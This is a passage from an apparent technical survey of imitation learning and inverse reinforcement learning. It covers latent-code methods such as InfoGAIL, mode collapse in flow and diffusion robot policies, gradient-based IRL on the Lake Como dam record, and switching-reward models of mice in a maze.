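$$L_I(\pi,Q) = H(c) + E[\log Q(c\,|\,\tau)] \le I(c;\tau),$$

which the algorithm can compute and push up. InfoGAIL subtracts $\lambda_1 L_I$ from the objective that the policy minimizes. With two equally likely codes, $H(c)$ is 0.69. If the behaviour is distinct enough for $Q$ to give the right code a probability of 0.9 every time, the bound is 0.59. If the policy ignores the code, $Q$ can do no better than 0.5 and the bound is zero.

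Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, derive the same extra term differently. They start from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and look for a policy whose actions are varied when the code $c$ is unspecified but predictable when it is given, which means making $H(\pi(a|s)) - H(\pi(a|s,c))$ large. They call the code a "latent intention", which overstates what it represents, because the method does not fit a reward for each of its values.

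Their demonstrations came from simulated robots with trained policies, and they shuffled the state-action pairs so that the learner had no information about order. With one code value per skill, the results were:

| Simulated robot | Skills demonstrated | With the information term | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm | Reaching 2 targets | Both | One |
| Two-jointed arm | Reaching 4 targets | All four | Two |
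| Two-legged walker | Running forwards, running backwards, jumping | All three, near expert level | Jumping only |
| Humanoid | Running forwards, running backwards, balancing | All three, but running backwards is worse than the expert | Balancing only |

In a fourth environment, an arm learned to grasp a block and to push it, but a person had to change the code by hand between the two. (Later methods infer such switches from recordings, including the BridgeData collection of robot demonstrations.)

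Li and colleagues used human driving in a racing simulator, with 80 trajectories of 100 frames for each task. The only inputs were camera images and a few readings from the car. Without labels, InfoGAIL separated turns on the inside lane from turns on the outside lane almost perfectly. For overtaking, $Q$ assigned 81.9 per cent of the demonstrators' state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4 per cent for simple clustering and 90.8 per cent for an image classifier. The paper also reports that the car drove slightly further than the human before crashing, but those runs had no latent code and added a reward for speed, so they are not evidence about modes.

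### Codes that mean nothing and codes that mean too much

The information term does not guarantee that the policy will use the code. If the policy ignores $c$ early in training, $Q$ has nothing to learn and outputs 0.5 whatever the policy does, so small changes to the policy earn no bonus. EM got stuck in the same way when both kinds of mouse started with a turning rate of 0.5. Random variation usually breaks this symmetry, but only if the bonus is large enough relative to the discriminator's signal. Hausman and colleagues advise watching the error of $Q$. If it stays high, they increase the weight on the information term or add noise to the discriminator's inputs.

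Too much weight causes the opposite problem, because the bonus rewards any detectable difference between codes, whether or not the demonstrators differed. Hausman and colleagues gave the arm a single target, demonstrations that reached it in one consistent way, and two code values. The policy learned two different paths to the target. They present this as discovering different ways to do a task, which is fair and could be useful if one path is blocked, but it would be false to conclude that the demonstrators used two different paths.

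The assumed $p(c)$ can also distort the result. If 70 per cent of demonstrators go left but the two codes are equally likely, giving each direction its own code makes the policy go left only 50 per cent of the time. Matching the data requires one code that always goes left and another that goes left 40 per cent of the time. This lowers the mutual information from 0.69 to 0.27, so the imitation and mutual-information terms of the objective conflict.

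Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, obtain the code from the demonstrations instead. Their method is a variational autoencoder. An encoder $q$ reads a whole demonstration and assigns it to one of several categories, and a policy then has to reproduce the recorded actions from the states and the category. Training maximizes

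$$E_{q(c|\tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\,|\,s_t,c)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c\,|\,\tau)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

The autoencoder needs no discriminator and no trial runs. It penalizes information in the code, whereas InfoGAIL encourages it. With four equally common categories, a confident assignment incurs a penalty of $\log 4 = 1.39$. Over a 50-step demonstration, using the code improves the objective if knowing the category raises the log-probability of each action by more than 0.028 on average. The penalty discourages invented distinctions, which do not help to reproduce the recording, but it can also discard real ones. Datres and colleagues prove that if the penalty is multiplied by $\beta$, the code retains at most a constant divided by $\beta$ of information.

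Hsiao and colleagues tested a simulated arm on four targets, with 600 demonstrations of each and 400 test runs. Plain cloning succeeded in 33 per cent of runs, and about three quarters of those successes were at the same target. The success rate was 50 per cent with a continuous code drawn at random, 98 per cent with the categorical code, and 100 per cent when cloning used the true labels. With too few categories, the method merged similar behaviours. With too many, it found every behaviour but split some in two. The number of categories is therefore not a count of skills, just as the number of clusters in the puddle grid was not a count of goals.

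### Current robot policies

Most recent robot policies have no explicit code. They generate a short sequence of actions from random noise, and the noise determines the mode. In flow matching, training mixes a recorded action $a$ with a noise sample $z$ to give $x_t = (1-t)z + ta$, and a network learns to predict the direction $a - z$ from $x_t$, $t$ and the observation. To act, the robot draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Diffusion policies are similar but learn to remove noise step by step.

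Flow matching also uses squared error, but it avoids the post because the averaging happens while the action is still mostly noise. Halfway through, a partial action 0.2 metres right of centre belongs to a right-hand demonstration with probability 0.69. At $t = 0.8$, the probability at the same position is 0.9997, so the average over matching demonstrations is "right".

Action-token models instead turn movements into discrete symbols and predict those as a language model predicts words, so they can assign probability to "left" and "right" without assigning it to the movements in between. The Behavior Transformer, an earlier related model, sorts actions into categories and predicts a category plus a continuous correction, as *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026) describes.

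Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, prove that an ideal flow policy divides the noise into zones, one per mode, and that each zone's probability equals the mode's share of the demonstrations. The noise therefore works like an unlabelled latent code. When they tested a trained policy on a task with four routes, noise centred on the average for the first route produced that route in 62 per cent of runs, against about 20 per cent normally, so the zones exist in practice but overlap a good deal.

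One obstacle is that a continuous map from noise to steering cannot jump from −1 to +1, so some noise values lead to a collision with the post. If steering changes ten times as fast as the noise near the boundary, about 4 per cent of draws end in a collision, and if it changes at the same rate, 38 per cent do. Datres and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which becomes more severe as the number of modes grows.

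Trained policies often fall well short of what the theory allows. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on demonstrations balanced between modes. In the Push-T task, a robot can rotate a T-shaped block in either direction. Eight of ten trained policies used only one direction in 50 runs, and the direction depended on the random seed. A denoiser computed directly from the demonstrations kept both directions, so the failure came from what the network had learned. Their remedy pairs each action in a training batch with nearby noise, which keeps the zones of noise for different actions separate.

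| Task | Runs in the commonest mode: standard | With paired noise | Task score: standard | With paired noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack blocks | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place bread | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Real humanoid, fruit to plate | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Real humanoid, can to bin | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The score is the share of the target covered for Push-T and the success rate on the other tasks. Recovering a mode can reduce reliability. In a four-mode task, the policy recovered a mode that the standard policy had lost, but succeeded in only 40 per cent of its attempts at that mode.

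Such collapse went largely unnoticed because the usual benchmarks barely test for it. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Regression performed about as well as flow on most of them. On four groups of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, flow scored between 0.4 and 4.8 percentage points higher on three and 1.4 points lower on the fourth. Averaging a flow policy's actions over many noise samples lowered its Push-T score only from 0.97 to 0.95, a much smaller drop than would be expected if the samples included both directions. Pan and colleagues attribute flow's remaining advantage on precise tasks to refining the action in several trained steps, with noise added during training.

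As in the corridor example, Pan and colleagues' regression policy ends up in the middle when the data have two real modes. But camera images almost never repeat exactly, so each recorded observation comes with only one action. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that such data could come from a demonstrator who picks a side at random or from one whose choice is determined by the scene but flips with tiny changes in it. When data are sparse, diffusion policies learn the second behaviour.

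Chew Chia and colleagues' solution is to ask the demonstrator for several actions from exactly the same state. In a synthetic task with four modes and 1,000 recorded actions, a policy trained on one action per observation kept to a single mode at each observation, while a policy trained on 100 actions per observation spread evenly over all four. With 100,000 recorded actions, the advantage of repeated queries disappeared. In a simulated truck-unloading task, repeated queries improved the policy, but collecting the data took about 30 times as much computation. The method can't be applied to existing recordings of people.

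Developers who need a particular mode have largely gone back to labels. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a five-billion-parameter robot model that combines action tokens and flow matching. They warn that naive training on mixed data would average modes together, so they label recordings with speed, quality and mistakes, and add images of the next subgoal. But a policy can ignore a label, just as it can a latent code. On three real-robot tasks, Ma and colleagues gave a flow policy the desired mode as an input, and the policy followed it 41 per cent of the time. In two of the tasks, it never performed one of the two modes on request. Moving the starting noise to a separate region for each labelled mode raised the overall rate to 84 per cent.

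### Doing without a reward

All these methods avoid the assumptions that make inverse reinforcement learning fragile. They don't need features, a discount factor or a Boltzmann model of error. They can imitate a driver who always overtakes on the right out of habit as easily as one who does so for a reason.

Skipping the reward saves work, but it ties the learned policy to the conditions in which the demonstrations were recorded. Suppose drivers approach a stop line at 20 metres per second, start braking 25 metres before it at 8 metres per second squared, and stop on the line. On a wet road that halves the braking, a policy that copies them brakes at the same point and crosses the line at 14 metres per second. An agent that had learned "stop at the line" as a reward, and could account for the wet road, would start braking 50 metres before the line. The copied policies in the maze with the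 moved barrier failed for the same reason. GAIL can train under the new conditions, but it still tries to match the old pattern of states and actions, which may no longer be achievable or wanted.

Few direct comparisons use records of people. Islam tests a reward-based method against baselines that include multi-modal imitation, and the reward-based method performed better on one educational and three clinical datasets. The method also lets the reward change within a record, so the result doesn't show how much the reward itself contributed.

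### Is a learned code interpretable?

*InfoGAIL* uses "interpretable imitation learning" in its subtitle, while Hüyük and colleagues, who use "interpretable" in a different sense, classify multi-modal imitation as not interpretable. A person can set InfoGAIL's code, watch the car and see that one value makes it overtake on the left. The code can therefore be used as a control, though its values are numbered arbitrarily and the person has to name what each one does.

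The code is much weaker as an explanation of the demonstrators. A reader can't tell from "left" whether the driver was avoiding a slow lane, preparing for an exit or following a habit. A code can also be perfectly legible yet correspond to no difference between demonstrators, as in the example of the arm with two paths to one target. Values between the codes have no guaranteed meaning either. Li and colleagues blended the two codes for the turning task equally and took the resulting drives as a sign that the policy generalizes to some extent. But in the corridor example, a policy that responded to an equal blend with an action halfway between the two would hit the post.

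A better test would put a lorry in the left lane, tell people the code and ask them what the car will do. Someone who knew the driver's reward could work out an answer, but someone who knew only that the code meant "left" would have to guess whether the car changes sides, waits or hits the lorry. None of the three papers on latent codes includes such a test.

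## A dam operator over the decades: finding when goals changed

Lake Como, in northern Italy, drains only through the Adda river, where a dam has controlled the flow since 1946. Farmers downstream want the lake to hold back spring snowmelt until their fields need it in summer. But a full lake is more likely to flood the city of Como, which stands at the lowest point of the shore. The dam's operator has to balance these interests every day. In *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2020) asked whether that balance shifted between 1946 and 2010.

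They had daily records of the lake's level, inflow and releases, but they had no simulator and could not experiment with the dam. That rules out many of the methods described so far. EM clustering, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues designed it, has to solve an MDP for every reward it tries, and GAIL has to run its policy repeatedly.

### Reading preferences from small changes

Gradient-based IRL avoids both. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, built it on a basic fact about optima: if a policy is already the best available, no small change to it helps. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\mu(\theta)$ for its feature totals, as in apprenticeship learning. With a linear reward the return is $w \cdot \mu(\theta)$, and at an optimum its gradient is zero:

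$$\nabla_\theta\, \mu(\theta)\, w = 0.$$

The matrix $\nabla_\theta\, \mu(\theta)$ is the Jacobian of the feature totals, with a row for each policy parameter and a column for each feature. Each entry is the rate at which that feature's total changes as that parameter increases. The weights that solve the equation form the matrix's null space.

Suppose the operator's policy has one parameter, the amount of water to hold back in spring. Holding back slightly more would raise the score for water supply by 1 and lower the score for flood protection by 3. If the operator is content to leave the parameter where it is, the weighted gain and loss must cancel, so a point of supply must matter three times as much as a point of flood protection. If the weights sum to 1, they are 0.75 for supply and 0.25 for flood protection.

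With real data, the first step is to estimate $\theta$ by behavioural cloning. The second step estimates the Jacobian from the same $n$ trajectories:

$$\widehat{\nabla\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(\sum_{l \le t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,l}|s_{i,l})\Big)\, \phi(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})^\top.$$

The inner sum measures whether the operator happened to act as a policy with a slightly higher $\theta$ would. If the operator sometimes holds back more water than usual, and fewer shortages follow, the entry for supply is positive. The estimate therefore depends on the operator being a little inconsistent, because someone who always released the same amount in the same situation would leave no variation to learn from.

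The third step is to find non-negative weights, summing to 1, that minimize $\|\widehat{\nabla\mu}\, w\|^2$. This is gradient inverse reinforcement learning, or GIRL. It is fast because it doesn't compute how an agent would behave under each candidate reward. The Jacobian estimate is noisy, so in practice one subtracts a typical value from each feature to reduce the noise. In one of Pirotta and Restelli's simulations, 1,000 trajectories without this correction gave a larger error than ten trajectories with it.

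A reward can give a zero gradient without being the one the expert is optimizing. The gradient is also zero at the worst possible policy and for any feature that the policy cannot affect, so the method can put all the weight on such a feature. If there are more features than policy parameters, there may be many solutions. Adding a third feature to the one-parameter example would leave infinitely many. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli) adds a second test, which picks the reward that most penalizes departures from the expert's policy. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) narrows the set of possible rewards by using observations of several experts of differing skill.

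### Allowing for error in the Jacobian

Suppose the operator's policy has a second parameter, whose true effects are +2 on supply and −6 on floods. These effects imply the same weights as those of the first parameter. But if the effect on supply is wrongly estimated as +3, no weights satisfy both rows. GIRL then returns a compromise flood weight of 0.32, close to the 0.33 implied by the row with the error, because that row has the larger numbers.

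Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, correct for this with Σ-GIRL. They treat the estimated Jacobian as a draw from a normal distribution centred on the true one. They then look for the weights $w$ and the corrected Jacobian $M$, with $Mw = 0$, that make the estimate most probable. For any given $w$ the best $M$ has an exact formula, which leaves

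$$\min_w \; g(w)^\top S(w)^{-1} g(w), \qquad g(w) = \widehat{\nabla\mu}\, w,$$

where $S(w)$ is the covariance of the error in $g(w)$. Uncertain rows count for less. If the standard error of the second row is ten times that of the first, the flood weight returns to 0.25.

They also prove that the expected error in the weights is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{16\, d\, q\, \|\Sigma\|}{s^2 n}}$$

for $d$ policy parameters, $q$ features and $n$ trajectories. Here $\|\Sigma\|$ measures the noise of a single trajectory, and $s$ measures how sharply the Jacobian separates the right weights from wrong ones. Halving the bound takes four times as many trajectories. The proof assumes that the true weights are unique and the noise covariance is known. In practice the covariance has to come from the same data, and the minimization can have several local solutions, which GIRL's cannot.

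### Lane changes and reposts

To handle several experts, Ramponi and colleagues use EM clustering again, with Σ-GIRL to refit each cluster's weights. Unlike Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, they assume the analyst knows who produced each trajectory. On a grid with puddles, their method correctly grouped agents that avoided the puddles by different routes. With 100 demonstrations per agent, it took 1.5 seconds, while the older algorithm took 93 seconds.

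The group then tried it on people. Ten volunteers drove on a simulated three-lane highway, each for 50 stretches of 40 seconds, and chose when to change lanes while the simulator handled speed and braking. The reward had three features, all of them penalties: staying out of a free right-hand lane, changing lanes, and being close to the car in front. With four clusters, the method found these weights:

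| Drivers | Free right lane | Lane change | Distance in front | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 | Keep right, overtake slow cars |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 | Keep up speed, rarely use the right lane |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Moves right at every chance |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | Keeps right, slow to change lanes |

Asking for more clusters produced near-copies of these, which are easy to spot. As a check, the researchers trained a policy on each cluster's reward. In every cluster except the largest, drivers scored close to the trained policy under their own cluster's reward and badly under the others. In the largest cluster, training failed and the trained policy did worst of all.

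Drivers rarely change lanes, so the researchers gave lane changes extra weight when they cloned the drivers' policies. This step is questionable. The weighting helps a network predict lane changes, but it also makes the fitted policy change lanes more often than the driver did. The gradient should vanish at the driver's own policy, and there is no reason for it to vanish at the fitted policy.

In the Twitter study, Ramponi and colleagues examined why people repost. Between November 2018 and January 2019, they collected 468,304 posts from the 5,745 accounts that 14 users followed. The features were the popularity of the reposted post, the number of reposts among the last ten posts seen, and the time since the last repost.

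| Accounts | Popularity | Number of reposts | Time since last repost | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 | Ordinary users who repost popular material often |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 | Infrequent users |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 | A bot, a company and two HR managers |

The last group is the most persuasive result because the algorithm had no information about which accounts were commercial. But nobody recorded which posts the users saw, so the researchers assumed that each user saw a random 1 per cent of the posts from followed accounts. Most of the "decisions" not to repost are therefore guesses.

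The time feature also shows a problem with requiring weights to be nonnegative. It grows with the time since the last repost, so a positive weight means that the user prefers to wait. The researchers interpret the second group's weight of 0.65 that way, but they interpret the first group's weight of 0.44 as a preference for reposting often. That preference would need a negative weight, which the method does not allow, so the analyst has to know in advance whether users prefer more or less of each feature.

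### Cutting a record into intervals

Likmeta and colleagues treated each year of the dam's record as one trajectory. They assumed that the record divides into $k$ consecutive intervals, or regimes, each with its own weights. They could have run the clustering method with 65 "experts", one per year, but it ignores the order of the years and could put 1951 and 1994 in the same group.

Let $C(u,v)$ be the loss when a single set of weights has to explain years $u$ to $v$. The smallest total loss for the first $v$ years with $k$ intervals is then

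$$L_k(v) = \min_{u<v} \big[L_{k-1}(u) + C(u+1,v)\big].$$

The best split consists of a last interval and the best split of everything before it. There are 635,376 ways to cut 65 years into five intervals but only 2,145 possible intervals, so the algorithm fits weights to each interval once and combines the results. This is practical because each fit is a small Σ-GIRL problem. The 2,145 fits would take a lot of computation with a method that solved an MDP for every candidate reward.

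The algorithm finds the best dates for a given $k$ but does not choose $k$. Adding intervals never worsens the fit, up to the limit of one reward per year. The researchers therefore looked for an "elbow", the point after which extra intervals improve the fit only slightly. The loss fell markedly from one interval to two and more slowly after that, and they judged four or five suitable. They chose five because it was the easiest to interpret given the lake's history.

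### Five periods at Lake Como

The dam's reward had features for water supply, flood risk and drought risk. Fitted to the whole record, the weights were 0.34, 0.47 and 0.19. This agrees with an independent calculation of the best achievable trade-offs, in which the historical operation did very well on floods and poorly on supply. The five intervals looked like this:

| Period | Supply | Flood | Drought | The researchers' reading |
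|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1949 and 1950–1959 | – | Favoured overall | – | Learning to run a new dam |
| 1960–1988 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 | A settled policy |
| 1989–2002 | 0.06 shared with drought | 0.94 | 0.06 shared with supply | Caution after the flood of 1987 |
| 2003–2010 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.59 | Response to droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006 |

The dates are roughly what one would expect. The researchers describe the 1987 flood as the highest on record, and other floods followed it. They wonder why the cautious period starts in 1989 and not in 1988. A one-year error would not be surprising, but without error bars on the dates, we can't tell whether the difference matters. The bigger problem is that the researchers used outside events to help choose the number of periods, so those events can't independently confirm it.

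An independent list of floods, *Esondazioni storiche del Lago di Como* (2023), fits the last two periods less well. It records four floods in the 14 years from 1989 to 2002 and two in the eight years from 2003 to 2010 (July 2008 and May 2010), which is almost the same rate. An operator might still have worried more about drought after 2003, but it is hard to believe that someone whose city had just flooded gave floods no weight. The researchers warn that weights concentrated on one feature usually indicate badly designed features, and a weight of 0.94 is close to that.

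The features look doubtful. The flood feature is supposed to penalize small releases when the lake is high, and the drought feature is supposed to penalize large releases when it is low, but neither published formula includes the lake's level. The supply feature is $\max(\text{release} - \text{demand}, 0)$, which is positive when the dam releases more than the farmers need and zero when it releases too little. These may be misprints, but if the researchers fitted the formulas as published, the "flood" weight measures a preference for larger releases at any time, and the shift in 2003 means only that the operator began to release less water, as almost any operator would in a drought.

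Other work supports the general picture. Mason, Gazzotti and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Tradeoffs Evolution in Multipurpose Water Systems Operation*, simulated the operation of the same dam over 50 years as a repeated negotiation between competing interests. The simulation reproduced the recorded releases well, with an attitude to risk that shifted after very wet and very dry spells. Mason, Giuliani and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Modeling Dynamic Preference Evolution in Multipurpose Water Resources Systems*, attribute such shifts to availability bias, the tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. This support is not fully independent, because the two projects share a researcher and the negotiation model assumes that recent events drive preferences.

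### A change in goals or a change in the lake

The method attributes every difference between intervals to the operator's goals, but the lake's inflow also changed. Ranzi, Michailidi and colleagues (2021), in *Idrometria del fiume Adda*, find that upstream reservoirs altered its pattern. Gradient-based IRL can in principle account for this if the cloned policy is right, because each interval's Jacobian comes from that interval's data. Likmeta and colleagues used a policy whose average release is a linear function of the lake level, the previous day's inflow, the day's demand and the last two releases.

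Suppose the operator always releases a moderate amount until the lake reaches a certain level, then opens the gates fully. This rule is not linear, so a straight line fitted to a wet decade, with many days above the threshold, will have a different slope from one fitted to a dry decade. The two cloned policies will therefore differ, and the recovered weights probably will too, even though the operator's rule and goals never changed.

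The method also assumes that the operator behaves optimally within each interval, which conflicts with the researchers' description of 1946 to 1959 as a period when the operator was trying things out. An operator who is still learning can still improve, so the gradient is not zero, and the weights that make it as small as possible may not be the operator's preferences. Pirotta and Restelli caution that when the remaining gradient is large, the best policy for the recovered weights may be very different from the expert's. For agents that are still learning, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) uses the direction of improvement as evidence.

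Short intervals are also a problem because they contain little data. The period from 1946 to 1949 has only four trajectories, while five policy inputs and three features give a Jacobian of at least 15 entries. Four trajectories cannot determine how the errors in those entries vary together, and Σ-GIRL differs from GIRL in using that information. The method also estimates each interval separately, so data from neighbouring intervals cannot improve the estimate. On simulated transplant decisions, a similar change-point method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed, which Hüyük and colleagues attribute to small samples and to estimating each interval separately.

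Because the method starts from scratch for each period, it also cannot link a returning goal to its earlier occurrence. The operator favoured flood control in the 1950s and again in the 1990s. Likmeta and colleagues considered it unrealistic to group years that are not consecutive, but an operator could plausibly return to an earlier caution after a bad flood. The two periods could then share one set of weights, estimated from more data.

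## Mice in a maze: rewards that drift or switch

A thirsty mouse can change goals several times in an hour, while the dam's operator may have changed priorities a handful of times in 65 years. The mouse also keeps returning to the same few goals, so a method can reuse what it learns about a goal each time that goal recurs. Three research groups have published four methods that do this, all fitted to the same recordings of mice. The methods differ in whether they assume that what the mouse wants changes gradually or abruptly.

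Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published the recordings in 2021. The maze branches like a tree, with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 places in all. Every dead end is six moves from the central junction, where the mice enter from their home cage. Ten thirsty mice had free access to the maze for seven hours in the dark, and a port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten mice that were not thirsty had access to a maze without a port.

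A single fixed reward describes the thirsty mice badly. If a mouse gets a reward at every step it spends at the port, the best policy is to go there and stay, as the food mouse did on the nine squares, but real mice drink and leave. Whether staying is worthwhile depends on how long ago the mouse last drank, which can't be inferred from its location.

### Goal maps with drifting weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), let the reward change at every time step but build it from a few fixed parts, which they call goal maps. A goal map $u_k$ gives each place in the maze a number. The reward at time $t$ is a weighted sum of the maps, and each weight follows a random walk:

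$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon, \quad \epsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

If $\sigma$ is small, the weights can only drift slowly. With two maps and trips of 20 seconds, the model has $(127+20)\times 2 = 294$ unknowns, while fitting a separate reward for each place at each second would require 2,540.

The model mouse follows a Boltzmann policy with soft $Q$, recomputed at each time step as if the current reward would never change. It therefore never plans to drink first and then go home. The three later methods share this simplification.

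Fitting alternates between updating the maps with the weights fixed and updating the weights with the maps fixed. Both steps use gradient ascent, with a penalty on large values in the maps and the random walk as a prior on the weights. Ashwood and colleagues choose the number of maps, $\sigma$ and the discount factor that best predict held-out trips. A fit to about 4,000 decisions takes 20 minutes on a laptop.

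All trips share one sequence of weights, so the fifth second has the same weights in every trip by every mouse. This makes sense only if the trips resemble one another. The researchers therefore used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trips, each about 20 seconds long. The selection also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse, made while it was still learning the maze.

Two reward maps were enough for these trips, one with reward at the water port and the other with reward at home. A third map only repeated the water map. Water has the larger reward at first, and home overtakes it after about six seconds. The port is six moves from the central junction, so a mouse that passes one place per second would reach it at about that time. After drinking, it can't drink again for 90 seconds, so an immediate turn for home would explain the crossover at least as well as the gradual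 satiation and fatigue that Ashwood and colleagues propose.

The data also constrain the total reward more tightly than the separate maps. We could replace "water" and "home" with two new maps, one that rewards both places and one that rewards water and penalizes home. With suitable weights, the new pair gives the same reward at every second. If both pairs have the same overall size, the prior and the penalty don't distinguish them either, because Ashwood and colleagues use the same $\sigma$ for all maps. The data can therefore support the claim that water was worth more than home at the third second without supporting the claim that the mouse has a "water" goal and a "home" goal.

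### Intentions that follow a Markov chain

Switching within a trajectory is an older idea. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015), Nguyen, Low and Jaillet gave the example of a driver who takes the highway to lunch but changes route when an electronic toll takes effect. The method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues would assign the whole trip to one reward. Nguyen and colleagues instead give each state its own probabilities of changing from one reward to another, and use EM to estimate these probabilities along with the rewards. If the analyst records what influences the switches, such as the toll, the model can also predict switches in places that no driver in the data visited.

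*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models mice in a maze with rewards that switch. In its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the mouse has one of $K$ intentions at each step, each with its own reward. The intentions change according to a Markov chain, with a $K \times K$ table of transition probabilities that don't depend on where the mouse is or how long it has had its current intention.

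With the chain, the steps before and after a turn help identify the intention behind it. Suppose the food and water mice turn left at rates of 0.85 and 0.15, as before, and intentions change with probability 0.05 per step. If a mouse turns left, left, right, left, left, the right turn is probably a slip by a food mouse, although on its own it would suggest a water mouse. A slip has a relative probability of $0.95^2 \times 0.15 = 0.135$, about 64 times that of a change to water and back, which is $0.05^2 \times 0.85 = 0.002$. The expectation step does this calculation for every step of the record, with one pass forwards through the trajectory and one backwards.

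In the maximization step, expected counts of each change give the new transition table. The rewards come from a closed formula, which is the method's main computational advantage. With $\alpha = 1$, a Boltzmann policy implies that

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log \pi(a|s) - \log \pi(b|s).$$

If the mouse turns left 85 per cent of the time and right 15 per cent, the two $Q$ values differ by 1.73. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows each turn gives the difference in immediate reward. Each place gives a small set of linear equations, and the algorithm does not have to search repeatedly over candidate rewards.

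The closed formula needs a separate reward for every pair of place and action, which is more numbers than a policy can determine, as on the nine squares. Such rewards can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. The method's predictive score therefore measures how well $K$ copied policies and a rule for switching between them predict the mice's behavior. It is not evidence that the mice were pursuing rewards.

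Zhu and colleagues fitted the method to the 200 selected trips. They chose $K = 2$ intentions using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters. One intention, which they named "thirsty", leads along the shortest path to the port, and the other, "tired", leads back to the entrance. Mice switched from thirsty to tired more readily than from tired to thirsty.

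The new method predicted held-out trips much better than dynamic IRL, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that abrupt switches in reward probably describe the mice better than smooth drift. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching, because their method also beat dynamic IRL in a simulated grid where each had only one reward. They attribute that result to their more exact way of solving for the reward. Their method may also have done better because it has one reward per place and action, which lets it fit more policies than dynamic IRL, which has one per place.

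A bigger problem is that dynamic IRL makes the weights change at the same times in every run. The simulated agent sets out for the far corner and has a 30 per cent chance of changing its policy each time it hits a barrier, so the change comes at different times in different runs. Zhu and colleagues tried values of $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 10 to allow abrupt changes in the weights, but saw little effect. This is unsurprising, because the timing is shared across runs whatever the value of $\sigma$. The experiment shows that the timing has to vary between runs, which a drift model could also allow.

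### Switches that depend on place

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that selecting short, similar trips leaves out most of what mice do. They cut the thirsty mice's full recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, which gives about 30 times as many decisions as the selected trips. Their method, SWIRL, adds two kinds of dependence to the switching model.

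The first, as in the toll example, lets the probability of a switch depend on location. A mouse at the port has probably just drunk and is likely to want something else. The second lets the reward depend on the last $L$ places visited, so arriving at the port can be worth more than staying there. Fitting again uses EM, with forward and backward passes to infer the intentions and gradient steps to update the rewards.

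In a simulated grid where water was available once per visit, only the full model recovered the true rewards accurately, though letting switches depend on location was enough to recover when the agent switched. Both additions also improved prediction on the real mice. With three intentions and $L = 2$, SWIRL found one reward centred on the port, one centred on the entrance, and one spread over the rest of the maze, which the researchers call "explore". As expected, visits to the port fell near the ends of "water" stretches. Simpler versions inferred rapid switching between intentions and produced "water" stretches with no visit to the port.

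Ke and colleagues infer from this that mice take at least two locations into account as they navigate. The algebra doesn't support that for $L = 2$. If the reward depends only on the present and previous places, as in their published maps, then

$$Q(s_t, s_{t-1}, a) = r(s_t, s_{t-1}) + \gamma \sum_{s_{t+1}} P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a)\, V(s_{t+1}, s_t).$$

Here $V$ is the expected return from the next pair of places onwards. The first term is the same for every action, so it cancels in the Boltzmann formula, and the second term doesn't contain $s_{t-1}$. Within an intention, the model mouse's next move therefore depends only on its current place. The two-place reward has an effect because it is assigned to moves instead of places, and the better fit shows that this is a better description.

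Ke and colleagues also fitted versions with $L = 3$, the smallest value that includes memory of the route, and $L = 4$. Both predicted better than $L = 2$, which is the real evidence in their paper that a mouse's next move depends on where it came from. The inferred intentions hardly changed.

Four places still cover far less than 90 seconds. The model can represent a mouse that has just left the port, but it can distinguish a mouse that drank 20 seconds ago from one that drank two minutes ago only by their intentions and locations. If both are at the same junction with the same intention, the model gives them the same chance of turning back for water.

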